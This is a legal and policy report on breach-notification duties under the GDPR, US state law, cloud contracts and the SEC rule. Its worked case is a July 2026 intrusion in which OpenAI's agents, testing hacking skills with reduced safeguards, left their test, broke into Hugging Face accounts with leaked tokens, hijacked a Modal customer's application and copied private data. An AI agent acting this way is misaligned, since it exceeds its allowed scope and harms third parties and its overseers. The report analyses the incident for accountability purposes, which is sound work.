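The clinics' reporting period starts on the ninth day because the EDPB regards a controller as aware of a breach, in principle, once its processor has informed it. If the clinics report on the 17th, they are on time. The host and the booking firm have not missed a numerical deadline either, because Article 33(2) doesn't set one.

An authority could still object to the host's two-day delay and the booking firm's four-day delay. The booking firm's is harder to defend because it spent the time sorting patients by clinic, when it could have warned every clinic on Thursday and sent the details later, as the EDPB recommends. If both companies had passed the warning on at once, the clinics would have heard on Tuesday 8 September and their 72 hours would have ended on Friday 11 September, six days sooner. By comparison, the agents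 in the July intrusion were active inside Hugging Face for only about 58 hours.

A breach of a shared platform can also require many separate notifications. If the file covers 200 clinics, the booking firm must inform all 200, and each must judge the risk to its own patients and decide whether to report. The clinics can authorise the booking firm in their contracts to report on their behalf, although they remain legally responsible for the notification. This is probably the best arrangement for small controllers, because the booking firm knows what happened and most dentists have never filed a breach report. Contracts can also set a number of hours within which the processor must notify the controller, and the EDPB advises the parties to specify how the processor will meet this duty.

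### California and the other states

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code has a similar chain. A business that owns or licenses personal information must notify the affected California residents, while a business that only maintains the information must notify the owner or licensee. The statute set no fixed number of days until SB 446 introduced a limit of 30 calendar days, effective 1 January 2026. The bill became law on 3 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB446*, 2025). *California tightens data breach notification timelines, imposes 30 day notice requirement* (Data Protection Report, 2025) explains that the 30 days run from discovery of the breach or, where another business maintained the data, from the day that business notified the owner.

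California's law therefore has the same weakness as the GDPR, but with a longer final deadline. If the booking firm and its clinics were in California, and leaving aside the federal rules on health data, the clinics would have until 14 October to tell their patients, 39 days after the theft. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* notes that a business notifying more than 500 residents must now inform the state Attorney General within 15 days of notifying them; previously there was no deadline. The Attorney General may therefore learn of the breach from a letter that people have already received, whereas under the GDPR the authority usually hears first and can influence what the controller tells people.

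The 500-resident threshold seems to apply to each business that must send notices. If so, 200 clinics with 400 patients each could notify 80,000 people about one theft without any clinic having to tell the Attorney General.

The two regimes also have different triggers. California has no harm threshold, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California*, so a business can't avoid giving notice by concluding that the risk is low. But the California statute covers much less data than the GDPR. It applies mainly to a person's name together with something sensitive, such as a social security number or medical information, and to a username or email address together with a password. A list of names and phone numbers is personal data under the GDPR but wouldn't trigger the California duty unless it also revealed sensitive information, such as dental treatment.

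California's statute requires notification only if someone acquired the data, whereas the GDPR also covers access alone. This difference may be small for AI agents. A human intruder can look at a record without copying it, but whatever an agent reads goes into the model as text, and the agent's operator usually keeps a transcript.

All fifty states have breach statutes. Those that set a number of days for telling residents have mostly chosen between 30 (as in Florida) and 60 (as in Texas), while many others require notice without unreasonable delay. Many states, unlike California, excuse a business from giving notice if it finds that harm is unlikely. California allows extra time for the needs of law enforcement, and for determining the scope of the breach and restoring the system. Fisher Phillips' *California likely to soon require data breach notifications* reported signs that the legislator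 behind SB 446 might remove the exception for determining scope, as New York had done in 2024, but the final law kept it. A company still determining the scope of a breach on the thirtieth day can therefore cite that work as a reason for delay in California, but not in New York. Florida is unusual in also setting a deadline in days for the earlier stage, giving a company that maintains data for another business ten days to notify that business.

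### The July 2026 intrusion under both regimes

Hugging Face was the controller of its users' account details and probably the processor of any personal data that customers kept in private datasets. If the agents reached account details, Hugging Face had to assess the risk and perhaps notify an authority. If they reached personal data in a private dataset, it had to tell the customer regardless of the risk.

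Both duties depend on whether the private archives and database results that the agents took included personal data. The California duty is less likely to have arisen. The access tokens that the agents used function like passwords, but the statute refers to passwords and security questions, so whether it covers tokens is arguable. The agents also found the 14 tokens of 10 July in a public dataset, not on Hugging Face's servers. Finding them wasn't a breach at Hugging Face, although using them to access private accounts may have been.

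Hugging Face's timing looks reasonable on the public facts. It probably detected the intrusion on Monday 13 July. If it was reasonably certain that day that the agents had compromised personal data, its 72 hours ended on Thursday 16 July, the day of its public announcement. It was then still assessing whether the intruder had reached partner or customer data, which fits the short investigation that the EDPB allows. The report to law enforcement that it mentioned would not have satisfied Article 33, which requires notice to a data protection authority. Its general advice to replace tokens would not normally have satisfied Article 34 either, because a controller may use a public announcement instead of individual messages only when sending those messages would take disproportionate effort. The direct messages that Hugging Face promised could have satisfied Article 34.

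As a US company, Hugging Face might also have had to file more than one report. The GDPR covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A controller established in an EU country can usually deal with one lead authority, but according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, a controller with no EU establishment must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, even if it has appointed a representative in the EU. A platform with users across Europe could have to make more than two dozen filings within the same 72 hours.

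The delay in attribution didn't change any of these limits, but it could affect the assessment of risk. On 16 July Hugging Face had to allow for the possibility that a criminal held the data. From 20 July it knew that a company willing to cooperate had received most of it, which probably lowered the risk to the people concerned. This didn't reduce the risk from the copies that agents had placed in public datasets.

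The agents took over a Modal customer's application that ran a security benchmark and probably held little personal data. If it held none, Modal had no personal data breach under either regime. If it held some, the customer was probably the controller, and Modal had to tell that customer once it became aware of the breach. Neither regime required Modal to warn Hugging Face, even if Modal had noticed the attack traffic leaving its machines, because a processor's duty is to the controller it works for, and Modal didn't work for Hugging Face.

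OpenAI was also a victim, since its agents took control of one of its servers and read secrets from its cloud. The EDPB notes that a security incident can originate inside an organisation, so OpenAI had to consider whether the agents had reached personal data on its own systems. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, and if the agents had opened personal data it stored on the platform, breach law would have required Hugging Face to notify OpenAI of a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. The law did not provide for the message that OpenAI sent on 20 July.

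### Does the intruder's operator become a controller?

Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR apply to the controller and the processor of the data. OpenAI had not decided why Hugging Face held its users' data and did not handle it on Hugging Face's behalf. The California statute applies to businesses that own, license or maintain the data, and OpenAI did none of these things before the intrusion. So neither regime expressly required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents had done, even after 20 July, when OpenAI knew about it.

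One of the EDPB's examples is close to the July facts. A third party tells a controller that it has accidentally received a customer's personal data, and provides evidence. The EDPB treats the controller as aware from then on, which starts its 72-hour clock. By the same reasoning, if Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, its clock might not have started until OpenAI contacted it. The example doesn't suggest that the third party had to contact the controller, but it concerns awareness, so it doesn't settle what duties an accidental recipient has.

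A lawyer for the victims could reply that OpenAI became a controller of whatever its agents copied. The GDPR defines a controller as the body that determines the purposes and means of processing, which a body can do even with stolen data. The agents can't be controllers, because they aren't legal persons. OpenAI set the task, supplied the tools, reduced the safeguards and ran the computers to which the agents reported, so it is hard to see who else could have been the controller of the copies.

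The difficulty is that OpenAI hadn't decided to collect anything from Hugging Face. According to HSF Kramer, OpenAI maintained that it neither instructed nor foresaw what the agents did. A decision to test hacking skills in a sandbox is not obviously a decision to read third parties' datasets. An employee who takes an employer's data for private ends usually counts as a separate controller, but an agent can't be one. HSF Kramer also considers it untested whether an operator is liable for a rogue agent as an employer can be for a rogue employee.

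The argument that OpenAI was a controller is much stronger for the period after 20 July. By then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken data, and it was deciding which material to preserve, who could examine it and what to remove. Those are decisions about the purposes and means of processing, so OpenAI was probably a controller of any personal data in that material from then on, whatever its status on 11 July.

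Even as a controller of its copy of the data, OpenAI would not have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face, because that breach affected data for which Hugging Face or its customers were responsible, and OpenAI's copy only resulted from it. OpenAI would, however, have had to report a further breach of its copy. One may have occurred, because some of the files that the agents kept in the Organization 1 account were open to the public. If those files contained personal data for which OpenAI was the controller, leaving them exposed was a new breach, and OpenAI's 72-hour reporting period would have begun around 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face's credentials there. California law could lead to a similar result, since a business that stores a copy of someone else's data arguably "maintains" it and must tell the owner if it leaks again.

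Under the GDPR version of the argument, the warning would also go to the wrong recipients. A controller reports to an authority and, when the risk is high, to the people concerned. Article 14 might also require OpenAI to tell people that it had obtained their data from elsewhere, normally within a month and with an exception for disproportionate effort. None of these provisions requires one controller to warn another. Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had and where else the agents had been, and it would have learned this only if the authority passed it on. If an agent took only source code and passwords for software, there might be no personal data to report, in which case the argument would fail. A duty on operators to warn the organisations their agents enter would have to come from another law.

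### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising its breach rules, though no change had taken effect by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed the revision on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*), as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would extend the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 96 and let companies report through one EU-wide portal, the Single Entry Point. McDermott's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* explains that it would also raise the reporting threshold, so that controllers would notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, the threshold that already applies to notifying individuals.

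The member states, acting through the Council of the EU, agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They seem to have wavered over the deadline. A compromise text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the high-risk threshold and appears to have restored the 72-hour deadline. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the October position sets a 96-hour deadline and also revises which breaches controllers must report.

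The extra day would make little difference in the worked example, where the clinics' deadline would move from Thursday 17 September to Friday the 18th. The higher threshold would matter more. At present, controllers must notify the authority even of breaches they consider only moderately risky, and the authority can order them to warn people if they have misjudged the risk. Under the proposal, the same judgement would decide both notices, so a controller that underestimated the risk would tell neither the authority nor the people affected. The May text offers some protection, because controllers would still have to document every breach and the EDPB would publish lists of circumstances that do and don't create a high risk. But an authority would need a reason to ask for the records. A controller could plausibly place a breach like Hugging Face's, which involved limited datasets and an unknown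 intruder, just below the high-risk threshold.

The member states rejected the single EU portal in favour of national portals that respect differences between their laws, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that the Council's version includes an EU-level information point and provisions on cross-border notification. Industry groups had argued for the Commission's design. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), by the marketing federation FEDMA, called for one mechanism in place of 27 contact points, so that companies could concentrate on containing an incident instead of filing duplicate reports. The industry groups have a good case where a company must notify many authorities at once. National portals would help a company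 that has to report one incident under several laws in one country, for example under the GDPR and the network security directive NIS2, but they might do little for a US platform with users in all 27 member states.

Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed its own position. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned (Turki, 2026, in *Digitaler Omnibus*), so the existing 72-hour deadline and notification threshold remain in force. The May text would leave Article 33(2) unchanged, with no fixed deadline for processors, and the controller alone would still have to notify the authority.

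## Cloud providers and their customers: Microsoft, Snowflake and Salesloft

The GDPR gives processors no deadline in hours, so a cloud customer has to check its contract for how soon its provider must warn it of a breach. These contracts rest on the shared-responsibility model, which divides security tasks between provider and customer. Providers also use the model to decide which incidents are theirs, and therefore which ones they have promised to report.

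### How the model divides the work

The division depends on how much of the system the customer rents.

| Service type | Example | Provider secures | Customer secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A rented virtual server | Buildings, machines, network, and the software that keeps customers apart | Operating system, applications, network settings, passwords, data |
| Platform | A managed database, or a service that runs a customer's code | The same, plus the operating system and the tools that run the code | Its own code, who can reach it, passwords, data |
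| Software | Hosted email or sales records | The same, plus the application | Accounts, passwords, sharing settings, and what it stores there |

The customer's share of responsibility shrinks from the first row to the last but never disappears. Even with hosted email, the customer decides who gets an account. In the earlier example, the design studio was responsible for the password on its code-running service, although the cloud company owned the machines.

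The model covers prevention but offers little guidance on warnings. Under it, the studio should have set a password, but it is unclear whether the cloud company should tell the studio about strange jobs on its account, or whether anyone should tell the booking firm that the studio's account is attacking it. In its guidance for customers of Azure, its cloud platform, Microsoft uses the model to limit its own role. Microsoft does not monitor for incidents in the customer's area of responsibility or treat a compromise confined to that area as a Microsoft security incident.

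### What AWS, Microsoft and Google promise

Microsoft, AWS and Google all publish standard data protection terms with a clause on incident notices. Microsoft (2025) applies one set across its products. AWS (2025) wrote the terms compared here for its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service run from within the EU. Google's terms are from its *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
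|---|---|---|---|
| Whose security must fail | AWS's | Not specified | Google's |
| Where the data must be | Not specified | Anywhere, "while processed by Microsoft" | On systems that Google manages or controls |
| Which data | Personal data the customer uploaded | Customer data of any kind, and personal data | Customer data of any kind |
| Speed | Without undue delay after AWS becomes aware | Promptly, and within 72 hours | Promptly and without undue delay after Google becomes aware |
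| Customer's own misconfiguration | Not covered | Not covered, according to Microsoft's guidance | Not covered unless Google's security also failed |

If a tenant leaves a database open to the internet and an agent copies it, these clauses do not require AWS or Google to tell the tenant, even if their staff see the copying. Microsoft's wording is looser, so a customer whose password was stolen could argue that the thief still accessed data "while processed by Microsoft". Sharp (2026), in *What “72 Hours” Actually Commits Microsoft To*, reads both the Microsoft and the Google clauses as requiring a breach of the vendor's own security. That goes further than Microsoft's text, but it matches how Microsoft describes its practice.

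The contract may require a provider to report fewer breaches than the law does. The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach doesn't specify whose security must fail, so a provider that knows a customer's personal data is leaking through the customer's own mistake arguably has to report it under Article 33(2). This situation rarely arises, because a provider that doesn't monitor the customer's side seldom finds out about such leaks.

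AWS's notice clause covers only personal data, but most of what the agents took in July 2026 was code, credentials and test material. An AWS customer that lost only those things through a failure at AWS would have no right to notice under the clause, though it might have one under another part of its agreement.

Of the three, only Microsoft promises to notify customers within a set number of hours. The 72 hours start when Microsoft declares an incident, generally after its experts have diagnosed the problem. If staff noticed something odd on a Monday morning and Microsoft declared an incident that Friday morning, after finishing the diagnosis, the notice would be due the following Monday, a week after the first sign. The contract doesn't limit the time before a declaration, though it may often be short, because Microsoft can declare earlier and begins preparing notices as soon as its security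 team believes that customer data might be exposed. Sharp advises school districts, which must meet their own deadlines for telling parents, to ask Microsoft for the longest time it will allow between an incident and a declaration.

Microsoft may also hold back a notice if it believes sending it would increase the risk to other customers, for example by alerting the intruder before Microsoft can fix the vulnerability. The exception is sensible because a notice sent to hundreds of companies may well leak. Sharp objects that Microsoft alone decides when the exception applies, with no maximum period and no duty to reveal afterwards that it delayed. Microsoft's *GDPR Breach Notification* also makes an exception for personal data that Microsoft has confirmed is unreadable, such as encrypted files whose keys are safe.

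A notice sent on time can still miss the right person or contain too little information. AWS and Microsoft may send it by any means they choose, and the customer has to keep its contact details current, so a warning to an administrator who left two years ago would satisfy the contract. Directions on Microsoft (2022), an analysis of an earlier Microsoft incident notice, describes a message telling organisations that they were "in scope" but that Microsoft couldn't identify the affected data. A controller can't assess the risk to its patients or pupils from that. Google commits to describing which of the customer's resources the incident affected, in a later message if necessary.

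Customers have duties as well. Microsoft's customers must promptly report any possible misuse of their accounts or passwords. Google's customers that are themselves processors must forward its notices to the controller without undue delay. If the booking firm had kept its database with Google and received such a notice on Thursday, it would probably have broken its contract with Google by spending four days sorting patients by clinic before passing the notice on. In all three contracts, though, warnings pass only between companies that have a contract with each other. None requires a warning to an outsider that someone is attacking from a tenant's account.

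### Exchange Online, 2023: a customer noticed first

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email held in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. They accessed accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The fullest public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board brought together US officials and private experts to investigate major incidents. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) describes it as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

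The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Exchange Online let it open government and business mailboxes too. Both failures were plainly on Microsoft's side of the shared-responsibility model, yet Microsoft detected neither. The US State Department detected the intrusion on 15 June because it paid for a premium licence that included logs of every mailbox access, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual patterns. Few if any other victims had that licence. Microsoft switched the extra logging on for them afterwards but couldn't supply records of the intrusion because it had never collected them.

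| Date in 2023 | Who told whom |
|---|---|
| 16 June | The State Department tells Microsoft |
| 19 June | Microsoft tells a victim organisation in the UK |
| 21 June | The State Department tells the FBI |
| 23 June | Microsoft tells the US Commerce Department, whose data the hackers had first reached on 6 June |
| From about 4 July | Microsoft tells individual account holders |
| 10 July | Microsoft gives the FBI a list of affected accounts |
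| 11 July | Microsoft discloses the intrusion publicly and names the Commerce Department, without having warned it that it would |

For the first ten days, Microsoft assumed that the hackers had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, which would have made the breach largely the State Department's own problem. In Britain, investigators following Microsoft's early advice spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft discovered the forged tokens only on 26 June. A provider that promises to report breaches of its own security can therefore be wrong about whether one has happened, just when a warning would be most useful. Microsoft began notifying other victims before it knew how the hackers had got in, and its notices of 19 and 23 June are the best part of its response.

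Some of the later notices were less effective. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, received an email telling him to change his password, thought it looked fraudulent, and changed the password without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him that hackers had been in his account. Other victims took Microsoft's messages for spam, so the FBI decided to contact every account owner it could identify. It needed Microsoft's list, but Microsoft faced legal and contractual limits on naming customers to the government without their consent.

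The board was equally critical of Microsoft's public account. On 6 September 2023, Microsoft posted that the hackers had most probably found the key in a file left by a system crash. It soon realised that it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, and told the board so in November. It didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, with the stronger argument that customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would also think it had fixed the problem. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

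The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that cloud providers include basic security logs at no extra charge, improve how they notify victims, and disclose incidents even when no law requires it. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft thanked the board and promised "even more robust sensors and logs".

In January 2025 the Trump administration removed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing "eliminating the misuse of resources" in a memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. Four Democratic senators asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring the board back, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2026 the think tank Atlantic Council (2026) called on Congress to re-establish it with more staff and the power to compel evidence. The original board had to rely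 on Microsoft's cooperation, but it still examined when Microsoft knew of the intrusion, whom the company told and how well its staff investigated. In 2026, OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research excluded the quality of the staff investigation, among other subjects.

### Snowflake, 2024: stolen passwords and an intact platform

Snowflake hosts databases in which companies store and analyse large amounts of information. In April 2024 criminals began logging in to its customers' accounts with genuine usernames and passwords. Malware had stolen these from the computers of employees and contractors, in some cases years earlier, and the accounts didn't require a second proof of identity. Mandiant, which investigated the thefts, dated the earliest login it found to 14 April.

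Mandiant first came across the campaign when it traced one victim's stolen records to a Snowflake account. On 22 May, after learning that the thieves had reached other customers, it contacted Snowflake and began notifying potential victims. Snowflake published advice on detecting the intruders on 30 May. By 10 June the two companies had notified about 165 organisations that might be exposed. Ticketmaster's owner, Live Nation, was among the victims that disclosed thefts in stock-market filings.

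Snowflake maintained that nobody had breached its platform, and Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which it had hired, found no evidence that anyone had. Under a clause like AWS's or Google's, Snowflake would therefore have had no incident to report, but it warned its customers anyway.

Snowflake's defence was accurate but incomplete. A customer that reuses an old password and doesn't turn on multi-factor authentication has neglected its share of the security work. But Snowflake had chosen to leave multi-factor authentication optional, and later that year made it the default for new accounts. Each customer could also see only a valid login to its own account. Only someone who could compare many customers could recognise a single campaign, and 38 days passed between the first known access and the start of the wider warnings. Customers whose data was stolen in that time could have used a warning that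 other Snowflake accounts were under attack, but the shared responsibility model didn't make anyone responsible for giving it.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025: notice along a chain

Salesloft's Drift is a chat tool for company websites. Many customers gave Drift an access token for their Salesforce accounts, where they keep sales and support records. In August 2025 hackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team estimated that the campaign might have affected more than 700 organisations.

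The internet company Cloudflare, one of those customers, later published a detailed timeline. The first row below comes from Salesloft's account of Mandiant's investigation.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Hackers have access to Salesloft's code repositories; they later reach Drift's systems on AWS and take customers' tokens |
| 12 to 17 August | They explore Cloudflare's Salesforce account and copy its support records |
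| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes a report on the campaign |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft also covers tokens for other services |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its affected customers |

Cloudflare told its customers about the theft 16 days after the copying ended. It had learned of the theft after six days and spent the next ten working out what the hackers had taken. Some customers had pasted passwords and keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found and replaced 104 of its own access tokens that were in the stolen text. These customers had no contract with Salesloft and may never have heard of it, so they depended entirely on Cloudflare to warn them. A smaller company with fewer investigators might have taken much longer or left the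 support records unread. Cloudflare would probably have done better to tell all customers immediately to replace anything secret they had ever put in a support request, and to send the details later.

The first warnings were also too narrow. Salesloft initially said the incident did not affect customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce. Google then found that the hackers had used Drift's email tokens to read a few Google Workspace accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected with Drift as stolen. Early notices will often contain such mistakes, which is a reason to advise recipients to check more systems than the sender can yet prove were affected.

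Salesforce could fairly say, as Snowflake had, that its platform had no flaw. The same was presumably true of AWS, which hosted Drift. The hackers had valid tokens, so they could enter hundreds of accounts without exploiting a flaw in either provider's systems.

### Modal's position, and the case for wider warnings

A clause like AWS's or Google's would not have required Modal to notify anyone in July 2026, because Modal's isolation between customers held and the agents used a customer's open application. As in Snowflake's case, the provider's own defences worked, but here the agents targeted the customer's computing power more than its data, and used it to attack someone else. Even a clause requiring notice of any misuse of a customer's account would have required Modal to warn only its customer, not Hugging Face.

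A provider-wide warning would go to every customer that the same attack might reach, and perhaps to outsiders it was already reaching. The 2023 and 2024 cases are the best argument for it. One report from the State Department led Microsoft to 21 other organisations, and the Cyber Safety Review Board found that, because of the nature of the intrusion, only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. At Snowflake, an alert after the first few suspicious logins would have taken little effort and might have led other customers to change their passwords before the thieves used them.

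According to the Atlantic Council, cloud providers don't comprehensively disclose flaws in their own services when customers don't have to install a fix. Microsoft and Google committed in 2024 to publishing the critical ones, but each company decides for itself which flaws are critical. There is also no mechanism for checking whether a flaw found at one provider exists at others. The think tank is mainly concerned with vulnerabilities, so its evidence bears only indirectly on incident notices. However, it cites Oracle's handling of a 2025 incident to show that a company can refuse to acknowledge an incident when no policy requires it to.

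Confidentiality is the most common objection. A customer doesn't want its provider to tell competitors that hackers are in its systems, and Microsoft's and AWS's terms restrict what they may disclose about a customer's data. The Commerce Department's experience shows the concern is real. But a provider can usually warn others without naming the victim, by describing the method of attack and listing the addresses it came from. Hugging Face would have needed this information from Modal. A 2015 statute has protected US companies from lawsuits over sharing such technical indicators, but Congress let it lapse in September 2025 and then extended it only until September 2026.

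A more serious difficulty is that providers can see only part of what their customers do. Customers pay for privacy, and many encrypt their data, so a provider may know that an account is sending heavy traffic without knowing why. Google's terms state that it has no obligation to examine customers' data to work out which laws apply to that data. A duty to warn about everything a provider could have discovered would push it to inspect its customers' work. A duty limited to what the provider knows avoids this, but it also gives the provider a reason not to look, much as a duty based on attribution gives an operator a reason to neglect its logs.

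False alarms are also a problem, because agents that scan a network look much like the security companies that customers hire to do the same thing. The State Department's alert had gone off before for harmless reasons, and its staff had to investigate before they knew that this time the cause was not harmless. AWS sensibly excludes failed logins and port scans from its notices, because they happen constantly on the internet. If providers passed on every suspicion, more recipients would treat the messages as spam, as Microsoft's customers did in 2023.

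These objections count against a general duty to broadcast suspicions, but much less against a narrow one. Under the narrow duty, a provider that has confirmed an intrusion from one of its accounts must tell the account's owner and any target it can identify. It must also alert other customers if it sees the same method used against several of them. This rule would have mattered for Modal once it noticed the agents, which it may not have done by 9 July.

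### Extending shared responsibility to AI agents

The cloud model assigns tasks by layer, but an agent crosses layers. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), a trade analysis written after a CrowdStrike conference, proposes dividing duties by the stages of a decision instead: the intent behind the task, the authority given to the agent, its action, the consequence, and the recovery. Under this proposal, each stage and each handover between companies should have a named owner and a record that nobody can alter before the agent is deployed.

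Under this proposal, the vendor would answer for safe default settings, reliable audit records and open handling of incidents. The customer would answer for the task's purpose, how much authority it delegates and the decision to resume work after a failure. They would share evidence preservation, containment and communications. The analysis separates responsibility (who performs a task) from accountability (who must answer for the result) and liability (who pays), and leaves liability to contracts and courts. Some of its support comes from security companies that sell products for controlling agents and so have a commercial interest in more control.

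A contract that assigns reporting duties is most useful where several companies run an agent together. Suppose a retailer buys an agent from an AI developer, runs it on a cloud company's servers, and finds that it has broken into a supplier's ordering system. The retailer knows what it asked the agent to do, the developer may hold the agent's written reasoning, and the cloud company has the traffic records. The contract could require the retailer to warn the supplier within a day and the other two companies to hand over their logs at once. Without a contract, the three companies would have to negotiate these duties while the agent still had the supplier's passwords in its files.

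It would have helped less in July 2026. OpenAI was both the vendor and the customer of its own agents, so there was no handover between companies to document. Modal's customer and the holders of the stolen tokens did not help decide how the agents ran, and an agreement between vendor and customer gives such third parties no right to a warning unless it expressly includes them.

SiliconANGLE also describes the July Hugging Face intrusion in two incompatible ways, first as a series of unauthorised actions and later as an authorised but inappropriate action. The first description is correct. The distinction matters for disclosure because a duty triggered by unauthorised access would cover this intrusion but could miss an agent that has every permission it needs and emails a customer list to the wrong company.

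## The SEC's cyber disclosure rule for listed companies

Breach laws and cloud contracts mostly require notice to regulators, customers and the people whose data was stolen. Companies listed on a US stock exchange also have disclosure duties to their investors. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required most of them to make these disclosures by a deadline. The rule applies regardless of whose security failed, so a customer may have to disclose a break-in that its cloud provider wouldn't count as an incident.

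### The filing and its deadline

Listed companies use Form 8-K, a public SEC filing, to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form, adopted in July 2023, requires a company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must add it in a later amendment. It can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.

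US courts defined materiality over decades of securities cases. A fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to invest, or if it would significantly change investors' overall picture of the company. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) refused to set a threshold in dollars or as a share of revenue, because damage to reputation or customer relationships can matter to investors before anyone can put a figure on it. The prospect of lawsuits or regulatory investigations can also count towards materiality. A company unsure whether an incident is material should resolve the doubt in favour of investors.

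The deadline runs from the company's own decision, so a company could delay reporting by deciding late. The SEC therefore requires companies to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. A company would be delaying unreasonably if it postponed a committee meeting beyond the time the committee normally takes to convene, or extended its internal deadlines for assessing severity during an incident. A company that knows an intruder has reached its most valuable data can't put off the decision until it has traced every file.

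Suppose the booking firm in the earlier example is listed. Its hosting company tells it of the theft on Thursday 10 September 2026, and on Monday the 14th it decides that losing the patient file is material. Its Form 8-K is due on Friday the 18th, a day after the clinics' deadline under the GDPR. If the firm reasonably needed another week to decide, the filing would be due a week later, but the clinics' deadline would not change. Arnold and Llerena criticise this kind of trigger because the duty depends on the company's own assessment.

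According to the SEC, a company may warn similar companies and government bodies immediately after discovering an incident, and doing so doesn't mean it has decided that the incident is material.

A company can postpone the filing if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The initial delay lasts up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add up to 60 days more, but only for national security. Any delay beyond those 120 days would need the SEC's approval. An ordinary police investigation doesn't justify a delay, although many companies asked for that exception when the SEC consulted on the rule.

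### Systems that belong to someone else

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. This covers any systems the company owns or uses. During the consultation, many companies wanted "used" replaced with "operated" or "controlled", which would have excluded most cloud services. The SEC declined because a company could then avoid the rule by outsourcing all its computing. It also argued that a reasonable investor would still consider a serious data theft important if the data sat on a rented server.

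The provider and the customer must each decide whether the incident is material to their own shareholders, so both may have to file, or only one, or neither. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter the databases of Snowflake's customers. Snowflake is itself a listed company, and the thefts seem to fit the SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident at Snowflake because the data was on its systems and the logins were unauthorised, even though nobody had breached its platform. To decide whether to file, Snowflake would have had to consider how the thefts might affect its reputation and sales.

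The rule doesn't help a customer find out what happened. A company discloses what it knows, and it generally doesn't have to seek information outside its usual channels of communication with the provider. If the provider keeps quiet, the customer may not know enough to decide whether the incident is material, in which case the four-day reporting period doesn't start. Companies had asked for an exemption for this reason, or at least for more time when the incident was at a supplier, but the SEC granted neither.

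An incident doesn't need a malicious actor. The SEC generally treats accidental occurrences as unauthorised, and gives the example of a company exposing customer data by mistake. An agent that accesses a listed company's database while trying to finish a test would therefore count as an incident.

### Live Nation and AT&T

Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster, found unauthorised activity in its Snowflake database on 20 May 2024. A week later a criminal offered for sale what they said was the company's user data. Live Nation filed a Form 8-K at 5:24 p.m. on Friday 31 May, eleven days after the discovery, according to Board Cybersecurity's *2024-05-31 Live Nation Entertainment, Inc. Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). It used Item 8.01, the form's optional heading for other events, which has no deadline.

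That choice followed advice from the SEC's staff. Companies had been using Item 1.05 for incidents they considered minor, and on 21 May Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, asked them to use Item 8.01 for incidents they had judged immaterial or whose materiality they hadn't yet judged. The hackers were advertising the details of 560 million people, but Live Nation told investors that the theft had not had a material impact and that it didn't expect one. CUInsight's *Ticketmaster hit by cyber attack that compromised user data* (2024) quotes part of that statement.

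Live Nation was quite possibly right. Most people who want to see a particular singer have to buy from whoever sells the tickets, so the company may not have lost many sales after losing their data. But that judgement concerns shareholders, and someone whose name and card details were for sale would have weighed the incident differently.

AT&T took longer to disclose its breach. It learned on 19 April 2024 that someone claimed to have copied its call records, and its investigation found that the copying continued until 25 April. The records showed which numbers nearly all of its mobile customers had called or texted over six months in 2022, but not what they had said. The Justice Department approved a delay on 9 May and another on 5 June, and AT&T filed under Item 1.05 on 12 July, 84 days after it first heard of the claim.

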